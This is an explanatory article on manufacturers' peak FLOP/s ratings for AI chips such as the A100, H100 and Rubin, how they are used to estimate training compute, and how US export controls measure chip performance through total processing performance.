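# Peak FLOP/s: the rated speed of AI chips as a unit for estimating and regulating AI compute

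## What peak FLOP/s is and how chip makers arrive at it

Peak FLOP/s is the highest rate of arithmetic that a manufacturer states for a computer chip, in floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers whose digits and scale are stored separately, as in scientific notation. Training and running a modern AI model both take an enormous number of these operations. Companies do this work on specialized chips, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA.

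Manufacturers publish a peak for nearly every AI chip. Researchers use it to estimate how much computation went into a model, after reducing it for utilization, the share of the peak that a real job achieves. US export rules use a quantity derived from it, and analysts use it to combine different kinds of chips into one world total. All of these uses depend on the assumptions behind the manufacturer's figure.

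### An amount and a rate

A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does per second. A chip that ran at 312 trillion operations per second (312 TFLOP/s) for a full day (86,400 seconds) would do 312 × 10¹² × 86,400 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Manufacturers are careless about how they spell the unit. On its product page for the H100 GPU, NVIDIA writes the rate as "FLOPS", which looks like the plural of FLOP, an amount of work. When it introduced that chip, NVIDIA (2022) wrote that 256 linked GPUs could supply "one exaFLOP" of compute, meaning 10¹⁸ operations per second. Taken literally, one exaFLOP is an amount of work that one H100 would finish in about four minutes at its highest rating.

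Peak FLOP/s also depends on what counts as one operation. Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of multiplying inputs by weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and adding each product to a running total. Chips do both in one step, a fused multiply-add (FMA), which computes a × b + c. By convention, an FMA counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. NVIDIA (2020) gives both counts for the A100, the GPU it launched that year. Each of the chip's processing blocks does 64 FMAs, or 128 operations, per clock tick on 64-bit numbers. Counting each FMA as one operation would give half the official peak.

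### Deriving the A100's 312 TFLOP/s

A peak figure always applies to a particular number format, which sets how many bits encode each value and how those bits are divided between scale and digits. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but need less storage and circuitry, so a chip can usually process more of them at once. On the H100, for instance, going from a 16-bit format to FP8 halves the storage per value and doubles the peak rate.

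The rating also depends on which circuits do the arithmetic. In 2017 NVIDIA's V100 introduced tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction, whereas ordinary cores work through the elements one at a time. The V100's rating at FP16 is 31.4 TFLOP/s on its ordinary cores and 125 TFLOP/s on its tensor cores.

With that in place, the A100's peak takes three multiplications. The chip has 108 processing blocks with four tensor cores in each, so 432 tensor cores, and each of them performs 256 FMAs per clock tick at FP16:

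- 432 tensor cores × 256 FMAs = 110,592 FMAs per tick
- 110,592 × 2 = 221,184 FLOP per tick
- 221,184 × 1.41 billion ticks per second ≈ 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s

A contributor to the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?* checks the calculation by working backwards. Dividing 312 trillion by 221,184 gives 1,410 MHz, the A100's published boost clock.

This calculation multiplies a count of circuits by a clock speed, without timing a program. NVIDIA used the A100's boost clock, the chip's maximum frequency, according to a footnote to its ratings. Epoch AI, the research institute whose databases made such ratings a common reference, lists the A100's default clock at 1,095 MHz. At that speed, the same 432 tensor cores would peak at 242 TFLOP/s, 22% below the rated peak.

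The calculation also assumes that every tensor core has new data to work on in every clock cycle. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. If a task needs more bytes per operation than the bandwidth can supply at peak speed, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time and the chip runs below its peak.

The same method works for the H100. Its SXM version, which mounts directly on a server board, has 528 tensor cores, each twice as fast per clock tick as the A100's, and its rating of 989 TFLOP/s at FP16 implies a clock of about 1.83 GHz. Before the chip shipped, NVIDIA published preliminary ratings of 1,000 TFLOP/s at FP16 and 60 at FP32, and the FP32 rating rose to 67 in the final product. The FP16 peak also depends on the version of the chip. The H100 that fits a standard PCIe slot has 114 processing blocks, compared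 with 132 in the SXM version, and is rated at about 756 TFLOP/s.

### Sparse peaks

NVIDIA began listing a second tensor-core rating with the A100. The ordinary rating, 312 TFLOP/s, is the dense peak, for which the chip carries out every multiplication. The second, 624 TFLOP/s, is the sparse peak, which is twice as large and depends on a pattern of zeros that NVIDIA calls 2:4 structured sparsity.

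The 2:4 sparsity pattern allows at most two nonzero values in each group of four weights. If a row of weights is 0.8, −0.1, 0.05, −0.6, an engineer sets the two smallest in magnitude to zero, leaving 0.8, 0, 0, −0.6. The chip stores only 0.8 and −0.6, along with their positions, which it uses to select the two matching inputs. It then does two multiply-adds instead of four, which takes half the time, but NVIDIA counts all four in the chip's rated speed. NVIDIA labels the doubled figures "effective" TFLOPS, which is fair because the chip skips half of the operations counted in a sparse peak.

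This can be worthwhile for a finished model. In 2020, NVIDIA's method was to train the network with all its weights, prune it to the 2:4 pattern, then train the remaining weights a little more. The company reported virtually no loss of accuracy across dozens of networks, in tasks from image recognition to translation.

But the doubled figure does not apply to most of the training, because the long first stage runs dense and the zeros are introduced only afterward. The importance of each weight shifts as the network learns, so it is not clear until late in training which weights are dispensable. Speeding up training itself would mean imposing the zeros early, and in 2020 NVIDIA described methods for doing that without losing accuracy as "an active research area". In its specifications for Rubin, its newest generation, NVIDIA still rates training on dense figures only, which suggests that sparse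 training of large models has not become routine.

### Reading the H100 datasheet

The middle column of the table below gives the figures from NVIDIA's H100 SXM datasheet, and the right-hand column gives the dense peak for each row.

| Line on the datasheet | Printed (TFLOP/s) | Dense (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 34 | 34 |
| FP64 tensor core | 67 | 67 |
| FP32 | 67 | 67 |
| TF32 tensor core* | 989 | about 495 |
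| BF16 and FP16 tensor core* | 1,979 | 989 |
| FP8 tensor core* | 3,958 | 1,979 |

NVIDIA explains the asterisks in a footnote to the datasheet: "Shown with sparsity. Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity." The FP32 line has no asterisk because it refers to the ordinary cores, which have no sparse mode. TF32 is NVIDIA's own format, which rounds FP32 data to fewer digits so that the tensor cores can handle it.

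Two of the printed numbers are easy to misread. The figure 1,979 is both the sparse peak at FP16 and the dense peak at FP8, so a reader who sees only "1,979 TFLOP/s" cannot tell which is meant. The dense FP16 peak, which applies to a large model trained in 16-bit arithmetic, is 989, but the sheet prints that number only in the TF32 row, as a sparse peak. Someone who uses 3,958 instead of 989 for that training job will overstate the chip's speed fourfold.

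The sparse FP8 peak of 3,958 is 59 times the FP32 peak of 67. Each of these figures is the correct peak for some kind of work. Epoch AI therefore gives each format its own column in its hardware dataset and keeps tensor-core rates separate from ordinary ones.

### Blackwell Ultra and Rubin

After the H100, the headline figure switched to 4-bit arithmetic. A 4-bit code can take only 16 values, so NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, compensates by attaching a shared scale factor to every block of 16 numbers and another to the whole array. In its description of Blackwell Ultra, a GPU from the generation before Rubin, NVIDIA says NVFP4 is nearly as accurate as FP8 for inference (running a model after training), often within about 1%.

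The table follows the highest floating-point rating of each chip, with the dense rating in the same format beside it.

| GPU | Highest rating (TFLOP/s) | Format | Dense rating in that format (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | FP16, dense | 125 | 0.9 |
| A100 | 624 | FP16, sparse | 312 | 1.6 |
| H100 SXM | 3,958 | FP8, sparse | 1,979 | 3.35 |
| Blackwell | 20,000 | NVFP4, sparse | 10,000 | 8 |
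| Blackwell Ultra | 20,000 | NVFP4, sparse | 15,000 | 8 |
| Rubin | 50,000 | NVFP4, sparse | 35,000 | 19.2 |

The headline rating grew 400-fold from the V100 to Rubin. Faster hardware in the ordinary sense accounts for a factor of 32, which is the increase in the dense FP16 rating, now 4,000 TFLOP/s for Rubin. The remaining factor of 12.5 comes from number formats with fewer bits and from sparsity. NVIDIA similarly attributes the H100's "approximately 6x" gain over the A100 to 22% more processing blocks, twice the speed per block, clocks about 1.3 times faster, and a doubling from the switch to FP8. The company also advertises Blackwell Ultra as 7.5 times faster than the H100, but this compares a 4-bit rating with an 8-bit one. With both chips at dense FP8, the gain is 2.5 times.

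Memory bandwidth has grown about 12-fold since the A100, while headline peak FLOP/s has grown 80-fold. NVIDIA's specification page lists Rubin's bandwidth as 19.2 TB/s, but a July 2026 NVIDIA article on the chip's architecture gives it as up to 22 TB/s.

Blackwell Ultra's dense NVFP4 rating is not half its sparse rating, as it was on earlier chips. NVIDIA raised the dense rating by half, to 15,000 teraFLOP/s, and left the sparse rating at 20,000. A reader who halves the sparse rating, following the H100's footnote, gets 10,000, which is a third too low.

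NVIDIA rates Rubin's NVFP4 speed at 50,000 TFLOP/s for inference and 35,000 TFLOP/s for training. Footnotes on the current specification page identify the first figure as sparse and the second as dense. A reader who misses them could think that the chip's peak speed depends on whether it is used for inference or training, when the two ratings actually differ in how they count operations. A dense inference job presumably also peaks at 35,000 TFLOP/s.

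NVIDIA has not always included the footnotes, either. Its launch article, *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* (Aubrey), labeled the 50,000 only as "Transformer Engine compute", after the part of the chip that manages low-precision arithmetic. The article compared it with 10,000 for Blackwell, a gain of up to five times. But 10,000 is Blackwell's dense rating. The gain is 2.5 times between the two chips' sparse ratings and 3.5 times between their dense ratings. The Rubin datasheet that NVIDIA distributes through its partner PNY has a footnote mark on the training lines but not on the NVFP4 inference line.

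NVIDIA can argue that Rubin's sparse figure is the natural one for inference, because the hardware can create the 2:4 pattern while the model runs. On the A100, developers had to prune and retrain a model before the sparse mode was useful. NVIDIA's architecture article gives the example of attention, the stage at which a language model compares each piece of text with the others. Rubin computes the comparison scores densely, compresses them into 2:4 form, and uses only the remaining values in the later steps. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report from a chip-design conference, NVIDIA told the audience that operators switch the feature on with a flag and that most models need no changes or retraining.

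If that holds up, customers will use Rubin's sparse mode far more than the A100's recipe would have allowed, and comparing Rubin's sparse rating with Blackwell's dense one will be easier to defend. But the evidence at the conference came from NVIDIA itself. It consisted of benchmark scores in which sparse results tracked dense ones, and a pair of near-identical images that ServeTheHome called "one handpicked data point". The first step of attention still runs dense in NVIDIA's own example, so the whole attention calculation must peak below 50,000.

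People who repeat the number also tend to drop the "sparse" or "dense" label. NVIDIA multiplies the rating by 40,000 GPUs to describe a 100-megawatt data center with 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for inference and 1.4 × 10²¹ for training. ServeTheHome reported both totals, labeling them as inference and training but not as sparse or dense.

On the H100, the tensor-core rating doubled with each step from TF32 to FP16 to FP8, and sparsity doubled it again, so any one of these ratings was enough to work out the others. Rubin's dense rating rises 4.4-fold from FP16 to FP8, then doubles from FP8 to NVFP4, and sparsity adds another 43%. Its highest rating is 385 times its FP32 rating of 130 TFLOP/s. No rule of thumb converts between Rubin's peaks, so anyone who needs one has to look up the rating for that format and check its footnote.

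## Estimating training compute from peak FLOP/s, 2022 to 2026

AI developers seldom publish how many operations went into a model. They are more likely to mention which chips they used and for how long, and with a datasheet that is nearly enough for an estimate:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022) turned this formula into a step-by-step method, building on OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*. An outsider can often find the first two terms in a paper and the third on a datasheet, but usually has to guess the utilization.

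### Counting operations instead

The alternative is to leave the hardware out and count the arithmetic that the model requires. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, nearly every weight does one multiplication and one addition per token on the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction. That is 2 FLOP per weight. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, costs about twice as much, because most layers need one set of gradients for their weights and another for their inputs. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (in practice, per weight) per token:

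training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This rule is for dense models, which use every weight on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so only the active parameters count. The rule also omits the comparisons between tokens in the attention stage. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to compute accounting, treats these as a small correction for ordinary texts, but in a text of a million tokens they use the largest share of the compute.

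Epoch AI uses counting whenever it has enough information, because hardware estimates typically need an assumed utilization, which can make them less accurate (*Estimation*, the current documentation for Epoch AI's model database). Counting also gives the same answer whatever the number format, but it needs the parameter and token counts, which many companies keep secret. For a few models in 2022, Epoch AI had enough information to try both methods, and the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7.

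The software for measuring training compute directly was unreliable, though direct measurement would seem better than either method. Marius Hobbhahn tested profilers, programs that log what a chip does, for Epoch's work on compute trends. One profiler missed some operations and counted a single operation in an image-recognition network 16 times.

### Choosing a utilization rate

The 2022 guide recommended assuming 30% utilization for large language models and 40% for other networks. The evidence for these defaults included OpenAI's 2018 assumption of 33% and published figures ranging from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. A team from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying to maximize utilization reached 43% to 52%, and Hobbhahn's tests on a single GPU mostly gave 30% to 75%. Epoch's current documentation gives a range of 30% to 50% for large distributed training runs. When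 a model's utilization is unknown, Epoch estimates it from comparable models of the same period.

Epoch's standard example is ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. The company disclosed that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 V100 chips for one day or any equivalent combination. It did not give the number format. Epoch assumed FP16 on tensor cores, since a large company training a large model in 2020 had good reason to use the fastest option, and took 30% utilization because tensor cores are hard to keep full:

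2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Utilization has two common definitions. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations that the model mathematically requires. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines MFU as tokens per second times operations per token, divided by peak FLOP/s. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chip executes, including repeated work.

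MFU and HFU differ when engineers save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. This raises the computation from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to up to 8, so a run with 30% MFU would have an HFU of up to 40%. A hardware estimate needs to use MFU to match the 6-FLOP rule, and using HFU instead would inflate the result by up to a third. Neither is the same as the "GPU utilization" that monitoring software displays, which can stay high while a chip waits for data.

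### Why training runs fall short of the peak

Chips fall short of peak FLOP/s partly because moving data to and from memory takes time. Steps such as normalization, which rescales values between layers, involve few operations but a lot of data, so they account for a much larger share of the training time than of the FLOP.

Large models also have to be split across many chips, which then wait for one another. If engineers divide a model into four stages on different chips and pass 12 small batches through them per training step, the simplest schedule leaves each chip idle for 3/15, or 20%, of the time. Mixture-of-experts models add more traffic, because the sub-networks that a token needs may be on another machine. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a ratio of about 1:1 between computation and communication before the company's engineers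 overlapped the two. They reserved 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each GPU for communication.

Very small models can also have low utilization. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, gives MFU of 48% to 52% on four H100s for models of 560 million to 3.2 billion parameters. Utilization was much lower at 160 million parameters, where fixed overheads dominated, and it also fell at 6 billion.

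Failures also interrupt training runs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed about 78% of the unplanned interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The job still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

Even a chip that only multiplies large matrices usually runs below its rated speed. The rating assumes the boost clock, and the chip slows below that clock when it reaches its power limit. Horace He's *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* (2024) describes a test that ran at 258 TFLOP/s, 83% of the peak, while a second program reported 288 TFLOP/s for the same size of matrix. The second program used more predictable numbers, which make fewer transistors switch, so the chip used less power and could run faster.

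A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *H100 PCIe hgemm cannot reach peak performance* found a larger effect. Their H100 reached about 400 TFLOP/s against a rating of 756, and its clock had dropped from 1.75 GHz to 1 GHz. When the user multiplied matrices of zeros, the clock recovered and the speed passed 700. The slower clock alone would reduce the peak to about 430, so it accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. This case is severe because the card was running at 350 watts, while Meta's H100s could draw 700. Meta's throughput varied by only 1% to 2% over the day as midday heat affected clock speeds.

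AMD now publishes a measured maximum speed for its chips. Sander (2025), in *Understanding Peak, Max-Achievable & Delivered FLOPs*, distinguishes peak FLOPs from "max-achievable FLOPs", the highest rate a GPU sustains across a range of matrix sizes. Masters (2026), in *Completing the GPU Performance Picture*, adds a third measure, "typical attained FLOPs".

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, includes a similar limit for the H100. Its training runs averaged 558 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 56% of the 989 TFLOP/s peak and 70% of a suggested achievable maximum of 794.5 TFLOP/s. If that maximum is right, about a fifth of the H100's peak is unattainable even before any losses from memory or communication.

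### Checking both methods on Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because the inputs to both methods are public. Meta trained 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. For the hardware method, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. At the dense BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the GPUs could have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, which implies a utilization of 35%.

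Meta reported MFU of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training. Most of the gap probably arises because Meta's figures describe the speed of training while it was running, whereas GPU-hours would normally include time lost to restarts. If the job made progress 90% of the time, an MFU of 41% while running becomes 37% over all GPU-hours.

Attention could account for the rest. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses a fuller formula that adds 12 × layers × attention heads × head size × text length for each token. With Llama's dimensions and texts of 8,192 tokens, this term adds about 8% to the total and raises the implied utilization from 35% to 37%. The close match is partly luck, because Meta may have counted attention differently and the GPU-hours may include some work after the main training. Recomputation is probably not a factor, because Meta avoided it at this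 text length.

An estimator who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed 30% to 50% utilization would have arrived at 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is fairly accurate. Taking the wrong peak from the datasheet can cause a larger error. With the sparse peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, the estimate doubles to 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even at the correct utilization of 35%.

### Training in FP8

The choice of number format can cause a similar error, which is harder to spot because both candidate peaks are dense. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the count is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The main training stage took 2.664 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same 16-bit and 8-bit peaks. Utilization was 35% measured against the BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, and 17% against the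 FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s.

DeepSeek ran most of its matrix multiplications in FP8 but kept attention and several other parts in higher precision, so neither the FP8 peak nor the 16-bit peak fits the whole run. Either peak gives the right total if the utilization rate is measured against that same peak. Combining the FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s with a utilization of 35%, which is typical of 16-bit training, would wrongly give 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the count.

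Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports 390 TFLOP/s per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts model that Meta was training in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs. If these were H100s, as seems likely, that is 20% of the FP8 peak or 39% of the BF16 peak. Llama 3.1 had reached 400 TFLOP/s per GPU in BF16 on 16,384 GPUs. Each chip therefore ran no faster in FP8, even though its FP8 peak is twice its BF16 peak, but Behemoth was also harder to spread across chips and its cluster was twice as large.

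*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* avoids the ambiguity by dividing the model's operations by the dense BF16 peak, even for 4-bit training, and reporting the result as "BF16 MFU". This figure measures training speed, not how busy the 4-bit circuits were. It is easy to compare between formats, though it could in principle exceed 100%.

### Utilization in 2026

In November 2026 the American company Reflection published unusually detailed figures for Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% in steady running and 18% including the slow period after each restart, both against a dense BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, but only 77% of that time went into steps that it kept. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times and typically took 34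 minutes after a restart to get back to 90% of full speed.

| Run | FLOP by counting | GPU-hours | Dense BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.84 million | 989 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.66 million | 989 | 35% |
| Beam | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.23 million | 2,250 | 13% |

Beam's 13% is close to the 14% implied by Reflection's own numbers (18% of peak for 77% of the time). DeepSeek did the same amount of counted arithmetic in fewer GPU-hours on chips with less than half the peak FLOP/s, though FP8 helped. An outsider who knew only Beam's chip count and dates would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.3 if they assumed 30% of peak, or 3.9 if they assumed 50%.

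*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another language model, also gives low figures like Beam's, with an average of 21% for the main run, 14% in a later phase with longer texts, and about 8% in the phase after that. Reflection's MFU also fell, to 7.7% at a text length of 512,000 tokens, but part of that drop comes from its formula, which leaves out attention. Epoch's 30% to 50% still looks reasonable for large dense models, but it now seems too high for mixture-of-experts runs, at least when the estimate uses total elapsed time.

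### How large the errors are

Epoch gives each entry in its database a confidence label that corresponds to a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within 10, and "Speculative" within about 31. An estimate with unknown utilization normally qualifies as Confident, because the range from 30% to 50% is much narrower than the label allows. Beam is an exception, since assuming a utilization above about 38% would overestimate its compute by more than a factor of 3.

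An unknown number format adds more uncertainty. MedBERT, one of Epoch's examples, trained for a week on one V100, but the developers did not report the precision or whether they used tensor cores. Epoch says this could change the estimate by a factor of 4, which is also the ratio between the V100's FP16 ratings with and without tensor cores, 125 and 31.4 TFLOP/s. At 30% utilization, a week of training comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the higher rating or 5.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at the lower one. Epoch gives this kind of ambiguity as an example of what lowers an estimate's confidence level to Likely. It rates its GPT-4 estimate Speculative because the length of the run and the hardware are themselves estimates from secondhand reports.

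These errors are tolerable for Epoch AI's main purpose, which is to track growth over many years. Epoch finds that the training compute of leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a factor-of-3 error shifts a model by less than a year on the trend line. The same error is much more serious for deciding whether a particular model is above or below a fixed limit.

The long-run trend also depends on what counts as an operation. Epoch does not weight operations by precision, so an 8-bit multiplication in 2025 counts as much toward a model's total as a 32-bit one in 2015. The same analysis attributes part of the growth to larger clusters, longer runs and hardware FLOP/s, which rose 1.41-fold a year. Some of that hardware growth presumably came from the move to smaller formats, since 16-bit training was rare before 2019. The trend would rise more slowly if Epoch weighted each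 operation by its number of bits.

DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 training on two smaller models, for about a trillion tokens, and the training losses stayed within 0.25% of each other. If 8-bit operations contribute almost as much to training as 16-bit ones, an unweighted total, which counts them equally, is the right measure of how much training a model received. It is a poorer measure of how much the chips have improved.

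## Peak FLOP/s in export controls and compute thresholds, 2022 to 2026

Governments regulate compute both as a rate and as an amount. US export rules limit the peak operations per second of a chip or group of chips. The EU AI Act and several American measures count the total FLOP used to train a model. A datasheet is nearly enough to determine whether a chip exceeds a rate limit, but a training total also depends on how long the chips ran and how heavily they were used.

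The United States regulated computers by theoretical speed long before it regulated AI chips. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the older measure did not distinguish cheap commodity machines from specialized vector computers, so the government replaced it with Adjusted Peak Performance. The new measure counts peak 64-bit arithmetic and gives vector processors more weight.

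### Total processing performance

US export rules rate AI chips by total processing performance (TPP). The definition is in the technical notes to ECCN 3A090, the entry for advanced chips on the US control list:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (fused multiply-adds) per second, in trillions, so 2 × MacTOPS normally equals the datasheet's TFLOP/s figure. The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication. Only dense arithmetic counts, which excludes the sparse peaks NVIDIA lists at twice the dense rate. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest value among them.

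Multiplying the A100's dense FP16 peak of 312 TFLOP/s by 16 bits gives 4,992, just above the 4,800 at which the strictest controls begin. The H100 comes to about 15,800 at both 16 bits (989 × 16) and 8 bits (1,979 × 8), because halving the number of bits doubles its peak. A limit in plain operations per second would have needed to specify a number format.

This works only while speed rises in exact proportion to the bits saved, and NVIDIA's newer chips depart from that:

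| GPU | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 15,800 | no 4-bit mode |
| Blackwell Ultra | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

(The A100's 8-bit and 4-bit modes use integers.) Blackwell Ultra runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8, so its official TPP is 60,000, but a company training in 8 or 16 bits gets only the performance of a chip with a TPP of 40,000. Rubin's TPP jumps between 16 and 8 bits instead. TPP still varies much less with precision than the raw ratings do. From FP16 to FP4, Rubin's dense peak rises almost ninefold, while its TPP rises 2.2-fold. Because the highest value applies, everyone should calculate the same official TPP for a given chip.

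TPP gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one. Whether that weight is right depends on how useful 8-bit operations are, and DeepSeek's experiments found that training in FP8 worked almost as well as in BF16. A hypothetical chip with a TPP just under 4,800 and only 4-bit arithmetic could do 1,200 trillion operations per second, more than the H100 can do at 16 bits. Such a chip would be strange for training today but plausible for inference.

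### Chips designed around the limits

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, controlled chips that reached 4,800 on "bits × TOPS", an earlier version of TPP, and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. NVIDIA then made versions of two chips with slower links and the same tensor-core peaks. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut from 600 GB/s to 400 GB/s, and the H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s.

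The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route a year later. It explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips outside the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS dropped the link-speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself for a chip to be controlled. It also replaced "bits × TOPS" with TPP, after companies complained that there were several ways to calculate TOPS.

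Under a TPP limit alone, buyers could have avoided the controls by buying a larger number of smaller chips. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. The strictest tier also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. If a manufacturer cut an H100 into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 4,000, below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be about 19, the same as the whole chip's.

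A lower tier covers data-center chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 mm² of silicon to stay outside both tiers, nearly twice the area of an H100. A chip with a TPP slightly below 2,400 would need only about 750 mm².

NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, fits that gap. Its dense FP16 peak of 148 TFLOP/s gives a TPP of 2,368, and its full-size H100 die of 814 mm² gives a density of 2.9. NVIDIA also brought a gaming card under a threshold. BIS exempts chips that are not for data centers if their TPP is below 4,800, and the RTX 4090 was at about 5,300. The version for China, the RTX 4090 D, had 11% fewer cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

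The H20's memory was another matter:

| GPU | TPP | Links between chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but about 20% more memory bandwidth, which often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This was the first time the rules on AI processors restricted a chip for its memory speed when its arithmetic speed was within the limits. In July NVIDIA said the government had promised to grant the licenses.

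The US then moved toward allowing sales of much faster chips to China. According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the US would allow sales of NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a license, but BIS reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming denial as before, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

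Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts the H200 at a TPP of 15,832 and the MI325X at 20,800, with 6 TB/s of bandwidth. The MI325X figure uses a rounded peak of 1,300 TFLOP/s. AMD's rating of 1,307 gives 20,900, within half a percent of the limit, so BIS seems to have set the limit to fit this chip. BIS now limits memory bandwidth separately, so an H20-style chip with slow arithmetic and Blackwell's 8 TB/s of bandwidth would fail. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that bandwidth also matters for training, particularly for mixture-of-experts models.

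The January rule also caps each product's shipments to China and Macau at 50% of the number shipped to customers in the US. IAPS expects even that quantity to improve China's capabilities dramatically.

An independent American laboratory must also check samples from every shipment to confirm the stated TPP and bandwidth. TPP is hard to confirm with a test program because it is a theoretical maximum and real chips run below it. If a program reached 80% of the peak, about the suggested achievable maximum for an H100, a chip with a true TPP of 26,000 would measure as 20,800 and appear to qualify. The laboratory would do better to count the tensor cores and check the highest clock speed, which is how NVIDIA derives the rating.

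### Limits on whole data centers

Chip limits do not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in another country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

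"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit applies to a single data center or to several that operate as one. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* converts the limit to roughly 750 H100s or 330 Blackwell B200s. Up to 85 Rubin chips stay under the limit. One rack of 72 totals 10.1 million TPP, so adding a second rack would exceed it.

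A cluster of 757 H800s is just below the limit. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, these chips would take about 147 days to repeat the main training stage of DeepSeek-V3. They would take just over a year to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. The limit therefore makes the largest training runs impractical at any one site but still allows some serious training. A customer who could train well in 8-bit arithmetic would get up to twice as many operations from the same TPP.

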